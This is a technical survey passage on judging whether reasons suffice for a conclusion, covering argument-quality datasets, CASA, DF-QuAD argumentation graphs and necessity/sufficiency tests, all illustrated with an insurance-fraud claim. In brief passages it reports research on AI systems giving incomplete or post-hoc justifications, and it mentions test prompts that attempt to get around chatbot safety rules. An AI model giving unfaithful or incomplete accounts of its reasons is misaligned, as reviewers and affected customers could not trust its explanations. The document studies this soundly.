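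Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested whether language models can write such questions. They collected 220 passages from political debates and online discussions, and journalists and fact-checkers labeled nearly 5,000 questions about them. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. Eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, wrote three questions for each passage in a test set. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about 57% of its questions useful on average. Half the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, one of which asked what evidence the speaker provides for a claim. Claude also relied on a template about evidence, but it was better at choosing which claims to ask about.

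The models were much worse at recognizing useful questions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, with 0 being the level expected by chance and 1 being perfect agreement. The human annotators reached 0.54 with each other, but no model that labeled the questions directly got above 0.1 with the human labels. Agreement rose to 0.41 when Claude only had to match each new question to one that people had already labeled. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition on the same data. The entry's prompts gave a model the argument's scheme and the standard questions for that scheme, so the model did not have to work out for itself where that kind of argument tends to fail.

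### Classifiers trained on student essays

Stab and Gurevych built the first dataset for recognizing insufficient arguments. They took 1,029 paragraphs from 402 student essays, treated each as one argument, and had annotators label it sufficient or insufficient. The annotators labeled about a third insufficient. In one of these, a student claims that tourism harms natural habitats in the countries people visit, and supports this only with the damage to Australia's Great Barrier Reef. One example is not enough for such a general claim. In a paragraph labeled sufficient, a student argues that cloning will benefit transplant patients because cloned organs would match their tissue and shorten recovery.

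They then trained a convolutional neural network to learn which short sequences of words go with each label. It labeled 84% of unseen paragraphs correctly, compared with 66% for calling every paragraph sufficient. Pairs of human annotators agreed 91% of the time.

These results are less impressive than they look, because a program can get many of the answers from individual words in the essays. The words that best separated the two groups included "example", "instance", "my", "me" and "friend". Students tend to use these words when they argue from a single case or from personal experience, and such arguments are often weak. But the network misclassified the same 41 sufficient arguments in every run, and 35 of them contained an example, usually alongside other premises that were already enough. The burglary explanation contains no anecdotes, so a program that has learned to spot them has little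 basis for judging it.

### Regenerating the conclusion

Gurcke, Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation*, tried to test the step from premises to conclusion more directly. They reasoned that if the premises are sufficient, a reader should be able to infer the conclusion from them. They deleted the conclusion from each essay paragraph and trained a language model, BART, to fill the gap. A second model, RoBERTa, then classified the argument as sufficient or insufficient. In some versions of the test, RoBERTa was also given BART's conclusion to compare with the student's.

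| What RoBERTa read | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Premises and the student's conclusion | .885 |
| Premises and both conclusions | .885 |
| Premises and BART's conclusion | .878 |
| Premises only | .875 |
| The student's conclusion only | .553 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The best score, .885, matched human annotators, who reached .883, but BART's conclusions added nothing to it. A program that saw only the premises did almost as well as one that read everything, even though it could not have been testing whether the premises supported the conclusion. Gurcke and colleagues suspect that the models mostly learned what good premises look like, and that students who write good premises also tend to draw conclusions that follow from them.

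This makes such a classifier unsuitable for checking an AI system's reasons. In the earlier example, the same three facts justified an investigation but not a refusal to pay. A classifier that uses only the facts must rate both conclusions the same.

The idea behind the method is also flawed, because many conclusions can follow from the same premises. Failing to regenerate the original conclusion is therefore only weak evidence that the premises don't support it. Gurcke and colleagues examined 50 sufficient and 50 insufficient arguments and found that BART's conclusion matched the student's perfectly for only 10 of the sufficient arguments and 5 of the insufficient ones. For 29 of the 50 insufficient arguments, BART wrote a different conclusion that the premises did support. For example, one student described playing the guitar when studies go badly, and concluded that everyone should develop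 a hobby to express their emotions. BART wrote the much weaker conclusion that playing an instrument "is very important to me", which the story supports.

### CASA: adding the premise to an imagined situation

Three years later, Liu, Feng and Chang (2024), in *Casa*, proposed a method that needs no labeled essays. It treats the premise as a cause and the conclusion as its outcome, and estimates Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the cause would produce the outcome when both are absent. Their main example is the argument "You shouldn't trust Donald's views about politics. He's an alcoholic."

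CASA checks whether an argument's premises are sufficient to support its conclusion. One example argument is that Donald's political views are untrustworthy because he is an alcoholic. A language model first identifies the premise and the conclusion, and a simple grammar program writes the opposite of each. The language model then invents three situations in which both opposites hold. In one, Donald is sober, and his political views are trustworthy because they rest on his own experience and observation. Next, the model rewrites each situation to include the premise, changing only what the premise affects. Donald is now an alcoholic and no longer has a "sober perspective", but his views still rest on experience and observation. Finally, a smaller program that compares the meanings of texts checks whether each rewritten situation supports the conclusion. This one doesn't, because Donald's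 views still have a good basis. The argument counts as sufficient only if the conclusion holds in most of the three situations. If an argument has several premises, CASA tests each one in situations where the others are already true.

Liu and colleagues tested CASA on two collections of good and fallacious arguments. The first has 200 textbook-style examples from BIG-bench, a large set of tests. The second has 106 arguments from climate change articles that scientists had fact-checked. They compared CASA with asking the same language model directly for a verdict, using the best of four prompts. They ran both methods on small, 7-billion-parameter versions of Tulu and Llama 2.

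| Accuracy | Direct prompting | CASA |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench, Tulu | 59.5% | 77.0% |
| BIG-bench, Llama 2 | 70.0% | 79.0% |
| Climate, Tulu | 33.0% | 64.2% |
| Climate, Llama 2 | 51.9% | 67.9% |

CASA did better in all four comparisons, but about 72% of the arguments in each collection are fallacious. A program that labeled every argument insufficient would have been right about 72% of the time, which is better than CASA did on the climate arguments. Macro F1 is a fairer measure because it gives both labels equal weight, and that program would score about 42 out of 100 on it. With Llama 2, CASA scored 73.4 on BIG-bench and 61.2 on the climate arguments, compared with 66.8 and 48.0 for direct prompting. So CASA helped these models tell good arguments from bad ones, though it still made many mistakes.

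Along with its verdict, CASA produces a concrete objection. Liu and colleagues took student arguments that CASA had classified as insufficient, had GPT-4 revise them to meet the objections, and asked people to compare the revisions with the originals. When CASA used Llama 2, people thought the revision was better supported in 58% of cases and the original in 7%. When Llama 2 wrote objections without CASA, the figures were 51% and 26%. In the burglary claim, the handler could check an objection such as "the customer has just moved house."

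However, a majority vote over three situations is too coarse for decisions that need different thresholds. It effectively sets the threshold at 50%, whether a wrong decision would mean a short delay for an honest customer or the loss of the entire payment. Generating more situations did not help, because the model wrote shorter and worse ones when it produced many at once.

### Signs that are not causes

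CASA's more basic problem is that it treats reasons as causes. This suits the cloning argument, since a better tissue match would cause patients to do better. But many good reasons are only signs of what they support. Smoke, for example, is evidence of fire but does not cause it. Lists of argument schemes distinguish signs from causes. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), for instance, lists arguments from sign separately from arguments from cause to effect.

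Suppose a forest ranger sees smoke on 50 days and finds a fire on 45 of them. Smoke then makes a fire 90% likely, which is a very good reason to send a crew. To apply CASA, a tester would start with a forest that has neither smoke nor fire and add smoke. Adding smoke does not start a fire, so the probability of sufficiency is zero and the argument fails the test. A language model might write a fire into the story to explain the smoke. The argument would then pass, but only because the model had not followed the method.

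The reasons in the burglary claim are also signs of fraud. Losing a receipt does not make an honest customer a fraudster, and neither does finding the same camera serial number on two customers' claims, though the serial number is far stronger evidence. If CASA worked exactly as intended, it would reject both reasons without showing that one is stronger than the other.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler version that avoids this problem. The model generates situations in which the premise is true, and CASA measures how often the conclusion is also true. In the forest example, this would mean generating smoky days and counting the fires. On BIG-bench, the simpler version had a macro F1 of 62.5 with Tulu and 65.8 with Llama 2, about 8 points below the full causal version in both cases. The causal version was therefore better at detecting those fallacies, even though the simpler one is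 closer to what evidential sufficiency means. The simpler version still depends on the model generating fires, or frauds, about as often as they really happen.

### Why annotators disagree

Researchers usually grade these programs against human labels, but people often disagree about whether reasons are enough. Before their main study, Wachsmuth and colleagues had seven people rate 20 online comments using short guidelines. Liu and colleagues report that the three most consistent raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28 on sufficiency. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. After Wachsmuth and colleagues rewrote the guidelines, the two most consistent of the three annotators in the main study reached 0.44. All three gave the same score, on a three-point scale,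 to 37% of the arguments.

Stab and Gurevych got much higher agreement, 0.77 among three annotators, who had only two labels to choose from and first practiced together on 20 arguments. Liu and colleagues object that agreement falls to 0.14 on the arguments that at least one annotator called insufficient, and they chose not to use these labels. The drop is partly an artifact of leaving out every argument that all three annotators accepted. The overall agreement rate of 91% implies that any two annotators still agreed on about 72% of the remaining arguments, which is a lot of disagreement about the cases that matter most but not close to random guessing.

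Much of the disagreement arose because annotators differed on how strong a claim the conclusion made. One student wrote that watching television too often "can have a negative effect" on communication skills, and gave one example. A single example is enough to show that something can happen, but some annotators overlooked the word "can" and marked the argument insufficient. They also disagreed about claims with words like "many" and "some", which leave unclear how much evidence is needed. Length also seems to have mattered, since one annotator was unusually willing to accept arguments with many premises.

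Two people can also agree about the evidence and still give different labels, if one is judging whether it justifies an investigation and the other whether it justifies refusing to pay. This disagreement is likely when the instructions use the word "enough" without naming the decision and its threshold for evidence.

### Current models as judges

The language models behind CASA are now far out of date, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether a modern model can judge an argument just by reading it. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, gave eleven models 46 tasks that involve arguments, and concluded that judging the quality of arguments was the hardest skill for them. The best model, GPT-4.1, had an average F1 of only .477 on the quality tasks, and larger models did little better than smaller ones from the same family. The quality tasks include ranking arguments and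 spotting claims that need rewriting, so they do not measure sufficiency on its own. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, came closer to testing sufficiency. They had twelve downloadable models compare pairs of arguments on their logic, persuasiveness and contribution to the debate. For logic, one version of the prompt told the models to consider which argument's premises better justified its conclusion. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, reached a kappa of 0.493 with human judgments across all three dimensions. But only one crowdworker judged each pair, so it is unknown whether two people would have agreed with each other more often than Llama agreed with the crowdworker.

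Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, combined critical questions with the criteria for cogency to test nine newer models on 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme of each model's argument and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma, and the model being tested then had to answer them. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, graded the answers for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. The models mostly defended their arguments well. When they failed, it was mainly because their claims did not adequately support the conclusion or because they had not fully addressed the questions. For every model that Henselmans and colleagues could compare, the reasoning written before a verdict also held up better than the justification given afterwards.

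This shows where the judges thought the arguments were weak, but it is less clear that they were right. They agreed on 89.6% of their decisions about whether a defense had failed, but if failures are rare, agreement would be high by chance. Two judges that each passed 90% of the defenses at random would agree 82% of the time. Failures were also more common in answers with more hedging. Models may hedge when their reasons are weak, but the judges may also have marked down cautious wording, which would be a mistake because a cautious claim needs less evidence, as the television example shows. Finally, a model may answer questions well by adding support that its original explanation lacked, so a good defense does not show that its original reasons were enough.

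Judge models can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three judge models with three human annotators on legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In ratings of how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the humans. Yet each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). The human figures are low partly because the annotators gave nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5, which leaves little variation to measure. Their scores were usually within a point of each other.

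Judges do much better when asked a specific question with a checkable answer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations that models gave for denying requests. If a request fails for two reasons and the explanation mentions only one, the explanation is true, but someone who fixes that problem will get another denial. Three judge models rated whether the reasons were correct, and gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. An explanation that would lead to approval got a higher rating than one that wouldn't only 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the judges instead rated whether acting on the explanation would succeed, the figure rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but only 67% for Qwen3.8-27B.

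The burglary claim allows a similarly specific question, although the issue there is whether the evidence is strong enough, not whether a fix would work. The insurer could ask a judge model what share of customers with all three features turn out to be fraudsters, instead of asking whether the three reasons are sufficient. It could then check the answer against its own records and apply the threshold for its decision.

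## Calculating a conclusion's strength from arguments for and against

A handler who asks whether three reasons are enough also has to weigh them against any evidence to the contrary, such as a police report of a break-in. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents disputes as graphs, do this with a fixed formula. Each argument gets a score, and the formula calculates the conclusion's strength from those scores. In some recent systems, a language model writes the arguments and assigns the scores, but the formula still determines the verdict.

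### Supporters, attackers and the DF-QuAD rule

Researchers call the graph a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. It has a set of arguments, each with a starting score between 0 and 1, and arrows that show which arguments support or attack which others. The conclusion is one of the arguments, and the rest usually branch out from it in a tree. A rule then gives every argument a final strength, also between 0 and 1, based on its starting score and the strengths of its direct supporters and attackers.

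Most of the systems described below use a rule called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Rago and colleagues published in 2016. It combines all the supporters into one number and all the attackers into another. For arguments with strengths v1 to vn, the formula is:

combined strength = 1 − (1 − v1) × (1 − v2) × … × (1 − vn)

If there are no arguments on one side, that side's combined strength is 0. Now let b be the conclusion's starting score, s the combined support and a the combined attack:

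final strength = b + (1 − b) × (s − a), if s is at least a

final strength = b − b × (a − s), if s is less than a

For example, if the supporters are stronger than the attackers by 0.3, the conclusion's score rises 30% of the way from its starting value to 1. If the attackers are stronger by 0.3, the score falls 30% of the way to 0.

Suppose the conclusion is that the burglary claim is fraudulent, with a neutral starting score of 0.5. The two-week-old policy supports it with a strength of 0.6 and the missing receipts with 0.4. The police report attacks it with 0.5. Then:

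s = 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76

a = 0.5

final strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.76 − 0.5) = 0.63

Without the police report, the strength would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.88.

Arguments can also attack other arguments. The calculation then starts with the arguments that no other argument attacks or supports, and works inward to the conclusion. If "the customer has just moved house" attacks "no receipts" with a strength of 0.5, the strength of "no receipts" falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The combined support for the conclusion is then 0.68, and the conclusion's final strength is 0.59.

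### Repetition, base rates and the choice of rule

Now suppose the system adds a third supporter, "the customer had only just taken out the policy", with a score of 0.6. This paraphrases the stronger of the two existing supporters, so it adds no new support. But the combined support rises to 1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.904, and the conclusion rises from 0.63 to about 0.70. This is the same double counting that can inflate a likelihood ratio. DF-QuAD cannot detect it because the rule uses only the scores and arrows, not the arguments' meanings.

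Other rules give different strengths for the same graph. Two common ones first add the supporters' strengths and subtract the attackers' to get a total, E. The quadratic energy rule then moves the conclusion's starting score a fraction E² / (1 + E²) of the way to 1 if E is positive, or to 0 if E is negative. The MLP-based rule, named after a simple kind of neural network, usually converts the starting score to log-odds, adds E and converts the result back. *PeerArg* (Sukpanichnant, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) includes an example with four arguments, in which the last argument's final strength is 0.504 under DF-QuAD and 0.653 under the MLP-based rule.

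The table applies all three rules to the burglary claim. In the last column, the conclusion starts at 0.01 and the new policy is the only argument.

| Rule | Original graph | Police report removed | Paraphrase added | Start at 0.01, new policy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| MLP-based | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

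Under the last two rules, repeating the policy's start date makes fraud look more likely than removing the only evidence against it does.

The last column shows how differently the rules treat an initially improbable conclusion. If the strengths were probabilities, going from 1% to 60% would require a likelihood ratio of about 150, but DF-QuAD makes this jump for any supporting argument with a score of 0.6. The MLP-based rule is closer to weight of evidence because it adds to the log-odds. However, no single argument can multiply the odds by more than about 2.7, so even strong evidence, such as two claims listing the same camera serial number, would have little effect. A strength of 0.63 is therefore not a 63% probability of fraud, and an insurer cannot compare it directly with its thresholds for investigating or refusing to pay.

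### Language models that write the arguments

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced systems called ArgLLMs. Given a claim, a language model writes one short argument for it and one against it, or replies "N/A" if it has no convincing argument. A second prompt asks the same model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument is compelling. In a deeper version, the model also writes an argument for and an argument against each of these two arguments. The claim's starting score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence that the claim is true. DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's strength from these scores, and the system answers "true" if the result is above 0.5.

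They tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, with one layer of arguments:

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| Asking for confidence in the claim | 79% | 74% | 71% |
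| Chain of thought | 79% | 75% | 72% |
| ArgLLM, neutral start | 74% | 66% | 62% |
| ArgLLM, model's own starting score | 81% | 74% | 71% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain of thought. For GPT-4o mini, this is true only when the model also rates the claim itself, and using that rating alone gives almost the same results. With a neutral start, where only the arguments count, accuracy was 5 to 10 points lower than with chain of thought. A second layer of arguments raised the neutral version's accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On MedClaim, the larger GPT-4o scored 85% both when asked directly and with chain of thought, and 74% to 83% with the four versions of ArgLLM.

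One example shows how much the starting score can matter. The claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model gave the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, DF-QuAD would have given it 0.575. To end at 0.75, it must have started at about 0.71, so the two arguments added only about 0.04 to a starting score that the model never explained.

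Even with the same kind of graph and the same rule, the results can depend heavily on how the system scores the arguments. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) compared asking the model for its confidence with three more complicated methods. One of these, Eccentricity, has the model write ten versions of an argument and measures how much their meanings differ. With GPT-4o mini, two layers of arguments and a neutral starting score, asking for confidence gave 76.4% accuracy on TruthfulClaim, while Eccentricity gave 49.6%, no better than tossing a coin. Zhou and colleagues ran each test only once, and they had to rescale the raw Eccentricity scores, which may have made those scores worse.

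The choice of rule affected accuracy much less. When Freedman and colleagues replaced DF-QuAD with quadratic energy, most results changed by at most a point or two. With a neutral start and one argument on each side, both rules must give the same verdict, because under each the verdict is "true" whenever the supporting argument has the higher score. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that the strengths they calculate are interchangeable.

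### Combining models and adapting the graph to the task

A single model may miss arguments that another would find. In *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three small models each wrote up to three arguments about a claim. GPT-4o mini scored the arguments for relevance, accuracy and ambiguity, and DF-QuAD calculated the claim's strength from the combined graph of arguments.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
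|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, neutral start | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini also rates the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

MArgE beat GPT-4o mini on two of the three sets, and Ng and colleagues emphasize that it did so without directly asking GPT-4o mini for an answer. But the version that beat it had GPT-4o mini rate the claim on a five-step scale from true to false, which is close to asking. Adding this rating raised accuracy by about 13 points on average. The arguments may have contributed the remaining gain of 1 to 3.5 points over GPT-4o mini on those two sets.

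They also tried merging arguments with similar meanings to deal with repetition, but this lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Repetition could still distort a claim's calculated strength without affecting accuracy, because the true-or-false verdict changes only if the strength crosses 0.5.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, November 2026) tested newer models on 2,186 cases from six collections of debates. The systems predicted outcomes such as which side won a debate, whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case, or whether a reply changed someone's mind online. The new design, Qnt-Arg, writes arguments from the perspective of each person who spoke. It scores an argument's validity separately from its relevance, and takes the starting score from Perplexity Decider, a model that returns scores for a fixed set of answers instead of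 text.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, asked directly | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chain of thought | 75.6% |
| Perplexity Decider alone | 77.0% |
| ArgLLM, two layers, neutral start | 64.6% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers, neutral start | 74.8% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers, Decider's starting score | 78.4% |

Fitting the arguments to the task helped, since Qnt-Arg scored about 10 points higher than ArgLLM from the same neutral start. But the full version got only about 31 more cases right than Perplexity Decider alone. Most of the benefit came when Decider's confidence was low. When its confidence was at least 80%, adding the arguments corrected 25 errors but introduced 33 new ones.

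The fixed rule helped, since accuracy was only 75.1% when Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the same graph, scores and starting score and let it decide. However, many of these cases test whether a conclusion's calculated strength predicts what persuaded an audience, which is closer to plausibility than to evidential sufficiency.

For checking facts against web pages, Han and colleagues use another design, Qlt-Arg, in which the graph only sorts the evidence. If two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. The system accepts a passage if nothing attacks it, or if accepted passages attack all of its attackers. A language model then answers the question using all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of the accepted ones. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn,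 but according to the article below it, the hole was a tear caused by vomiting. The article's text had a credibility score of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacked the headline. DeepSeek answered "yes" from the passages alone, but correctly answered "no" when it also had the scores and the list of accepted passages.

When Han and colleagues used this design only for cases where the graph rejected at least one passage, it beat the same model without a graph in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. But the language model makes the final decision, so the verdict no longer has to follow from the graph.

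### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

An ArgLLM's verdict must follow from its graph, which is why its explanations are called faithful by construction. This is an important advantage over chain of thought, which has no such guarantee. Anyone who repeats the DF-QuAD calculation will always get the same verdict from the graph alone, so the graph has output sufficiency. A reviewer can also test whether an argument was necessary by deleting it and recalculating.

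The guarantee does not cover how the model chose the scores. Suppose a model gives "no receipts" a score of 0.8 for customers in one postcode and 0.4 for everyone else. The strength of the fraud conclusion is then 0.71 in that postcode and 0.63 elsewhere. Both graphs record the calculation faithfully, but the postcode does not appear in either. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "procedural faithfulness", which fits this guarantee better.

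Their results show that a system's verdicts can improve while its scores become less sensible. They trained a scoring model by running DF-QuAD on its scores and adjusting the model to bring the resulting strengths closer to the correct answers. The system answers "true" at a strength of 2/3 or more, "false" at 1/3 or less, and "uncertain" in between. With these cut-offs, the paraphrase in the burglary example would change the verdict from "uncertain" to "true". On 750 claims, training raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of a model trained to answer directly.

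They also checked whether the scores fell as the arguments got worse. The rank correlation with the expected order was 0.88 for the untrained model but 0.71 for the scorer with the most accurate verdicts. Adding rankings and paraphrases to the scorer's training raised the correlation to 0.92 but lowered verdict accuracy to 58.4% on these claims, although accuracy barely changed on a second set. Correct verdicts are therefore weak evidence that the individual scores are right, and readers need those scores to judge whether a particular reason is strong.

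The scores also change with wording. When the untrained model scored paraphrases of the same argument, the scores had a variance of 0.013, or a typical spread of about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training reduced this variation but did not remove it.

Relevant arguments may also be missing from the graph. If the model omits the police report, the fraud conclusion ends at 0.88 instead of 0.63, and the explanation still faithfully describes how the system reached 0.88. A model that writes one argument for each side can easily leave out the most important one. The arguments can also be false, since the 2024 and 2026 systems by Freedman and colleagues rely on what the model learned in training and do not check the arguments against outside sources.

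### Contesting a verdict by editing the graph

The graph's main practical benefit may be that people can see where they disagree with it and recalculate the verdict. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website for doing this. Before starting, the user chooses one of three rules for calculating strength. The user can then move a slider to change an argument's score, add supporting or attacking arguments, and upload documents for the model to draw on.

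In the burglary example, a handler who knows that the police inspected the house carefully could raise their report's score from 0.5 to 0.8. The combined attack would then slightly exceed the support, and the strength would fall from 0.63 to 0.48. Freedman and colleagues give a similar example from the original ArgLLM. A user noticed faulty reasoning in an attacking argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict from an incorrect "false" to a correct "true".

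They proved that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the conclusion's side never weakens the conclusion, and raising the score of one on the other side never strengthens it. But an edit may have no effect. For example, if one supporter already has a strength of 1, the combined support is 1 whatever the other supporters' scores are. The quadratic energy rule satisfies a stricter version of the property they proved.

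A person may accept that a fact is true but think it matters less than its effect in the graph implies. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) separates truth from relevance by giving each arrow a relevance weight between 0 and 1. The rule multiplies an argument's strength by this weight before combining it with the others. If the handler thinks a new policy is only half as relevant as its weight implies, halving the weight reduces its contribution from 0.6 to 0.3 and lowers the strength of the fraud conclusion to 0.54.

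Yin and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that searches for weights that give a conclusion the strength a user wants. For example, cutting the weight of the new policy to about 0.28 would lower the strength of the fraud conclusion to 0.5. Choosing weights this way is reasonable for film recommendations, one of their applications, because viewers can decide how much they care about the acting. In a fraud case, the relevance of a new policy depends on its likelihood ratio, so a weight chosen to produce a preferred verdict has no evidential value.

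Most edits affect only one case, so the same mistake can recur in the next. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, address this with a system called ArgEval. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor. A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds one general graph of arguments for each treatment. Each argument has a condition, such as the patient scoring below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For each patient, the system removes the arguments whose conditions do not apply and calculates the treatment's strength from the rest. If a doctor corrects an argument in the general graph, the correction applies to every later patient who meets that argument's condition.

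The test used 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The correct answers came from a set of rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version of ArgEval matched 88% of the answers, about the same as a language model that read the guidelines and rated each treatment directly. The worst matched 44%. The versions differed only in the language model and in choices such as whether a treatment's starting score was 0.5 or came from the model. Dejl and colleagues suggest that ArgEval is sensitive to these choices because any flaw in a general graph affects every patient. A doctor's mistaken correction to the graph would also affect every patient.

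## Removing, keeping and changing the factors a model cites

A reviewer who has an ArgLLM's graph can delete an argument and recalculate the verdict. Most AI systems have no such graph, but a tester can do something similar by editing the input and running the system again. If the burglary system cites the missing receipts, the tester can add receipts to the file to see whether that reason is necessary, or blank out everything else to test the reason's output sufficiency. Neither test needs access to the system's internals. Researchers run similar tests on the steps of a model's written reasoning, but the experiments described here edit the input or question the model about its reasons.

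### The ERASER scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for these experiments: the sufficiency measure described earlier, and a measure of necessity called comprehensiveness. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its original answer when it reads the full input x, and let r be the words cited as its reasons. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

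sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the burglary system gives fraud a probability of 0.90 on the full file, 0.55 without the three cited facts and 0.80 with only those facts. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.10. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction depended on the cited facts, but for sufficiency a low score is good. Some later papers, including *Lost in Interpretation*, instead count how often the answer stays the same, so in those papers higher sufficiency is better.

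For comparison, DeYoung and colleagues also scored words chosen at random. For a model that classified movie reviews, the words picked by LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093. Random words scored 0.058 and 0.330, so LIME's choices were much better on both measures. But in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, words chosen by the model's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, had a worse sufficiency than random words (0.583 compared with 0.487).

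These figures are averages of the results from keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of a text. The sentence pairs average only 16 words or word fragments, so the smallest selections contain one word at most, and hardly any explanation could do well on them. DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and did not claim that their scores were the best way to evaluate explanations.

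### Why one test is not enough

Suppose a burglary claim involves a new policy and missing receipts. The table gives the results of testing "no receipts" on three simple systems, each of which refers the claim.

| The system refers a claim if it has | After removing "no receipts" | After keeping only "no receipts" |
|---|---|---|
| A new policy or no receipts | Still refers | Still refers |
| A new policy and no receipts | Does not refer | Does not refer |
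| A new policy | Still refers | Does not refer |

The first system is a case of overdetermination, like the two marksmen in Pearl's example. A tester who only removes facts would get the same result from it as from the third system, which ignores receipts. The second system reaches its conclusion only when both facts are present. A tester who only keeps one fact at a time would correctly conclude that missing receipts are not enough, but could not distinguish this system from the third.

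Even together, the two tests can miss a fact that matters. Suppose a system refers any claim with at least two of three features, and a claim has all three. If one feature is removed, two remain and the system still refers the claim. If only one is kept, the system doesn't refer it. Each feature therefore produces the same test results as an irrelevant fact would, although the three together fully determine the referral. Testing every pair would reveal the rule, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each extra feature, from 8 for three features to 262,144 for 18.

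### Whether models cite the factors that matter most

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (2026) used both tests in *Necessary or Sufficient?* to check whether language models can identify the factors that matter most to their decisions. They created two tasks with 100 invented cases each. In the first, a model read a client profile with 18 features, such as age, income and financial goals, and chose the best of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it read a prompt for a chatbot and rated the risk from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from categories such as profanity, requests for illegal advice and attempts to get around the chatbot's safety rules.

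After each decision, each model chose from a fixed list the three features that had influenced it most, and ranked them. It was instructed to consider whether changing a feature would change the outcome, and whether that feature alone would determine the outcome. The ranking was therefore an attempt to predict the results of the two tests.

Pawar and colleagues then ran the tests. To measure necessity in the advisor task, they replaced one feature with the most different value available, such as the oldest age group for a client in the youngest. In the risk task, they deleted one risky passage. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the other 17 client features with "UNKNOWN", or deleted the other risky passages. They kept the list of advisors and the ordinary request in place, and ran each edited input three times. If M is the model, x is the original input, y is its original output and n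 is the number of valid replies, the scores for a feature f are:

PN(f) = (1/n) × Σ 1[ M(x with f changed) ≠ y ]

PS(f) = (1/n) × Σ 1[ M(x with only f kept) = y ]

The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so PN is the share of runs in which the output changed, and PS is the share in which it stayed the same. A one-point change in the risk score counts as a change.

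The second score, which Pawar and colleagues call PS, is a preservation rate: the test starts with a case where the feature and the output are both present, then removes other information. This differs from Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which concerns adding a cause where it was absent. As in the earlier example of a nearly empty insurance file, a feature can score highly simply because the model gives that output whenever its input is nearly blank. A tester could detect this by running the model on a profile with all 18 features blank.

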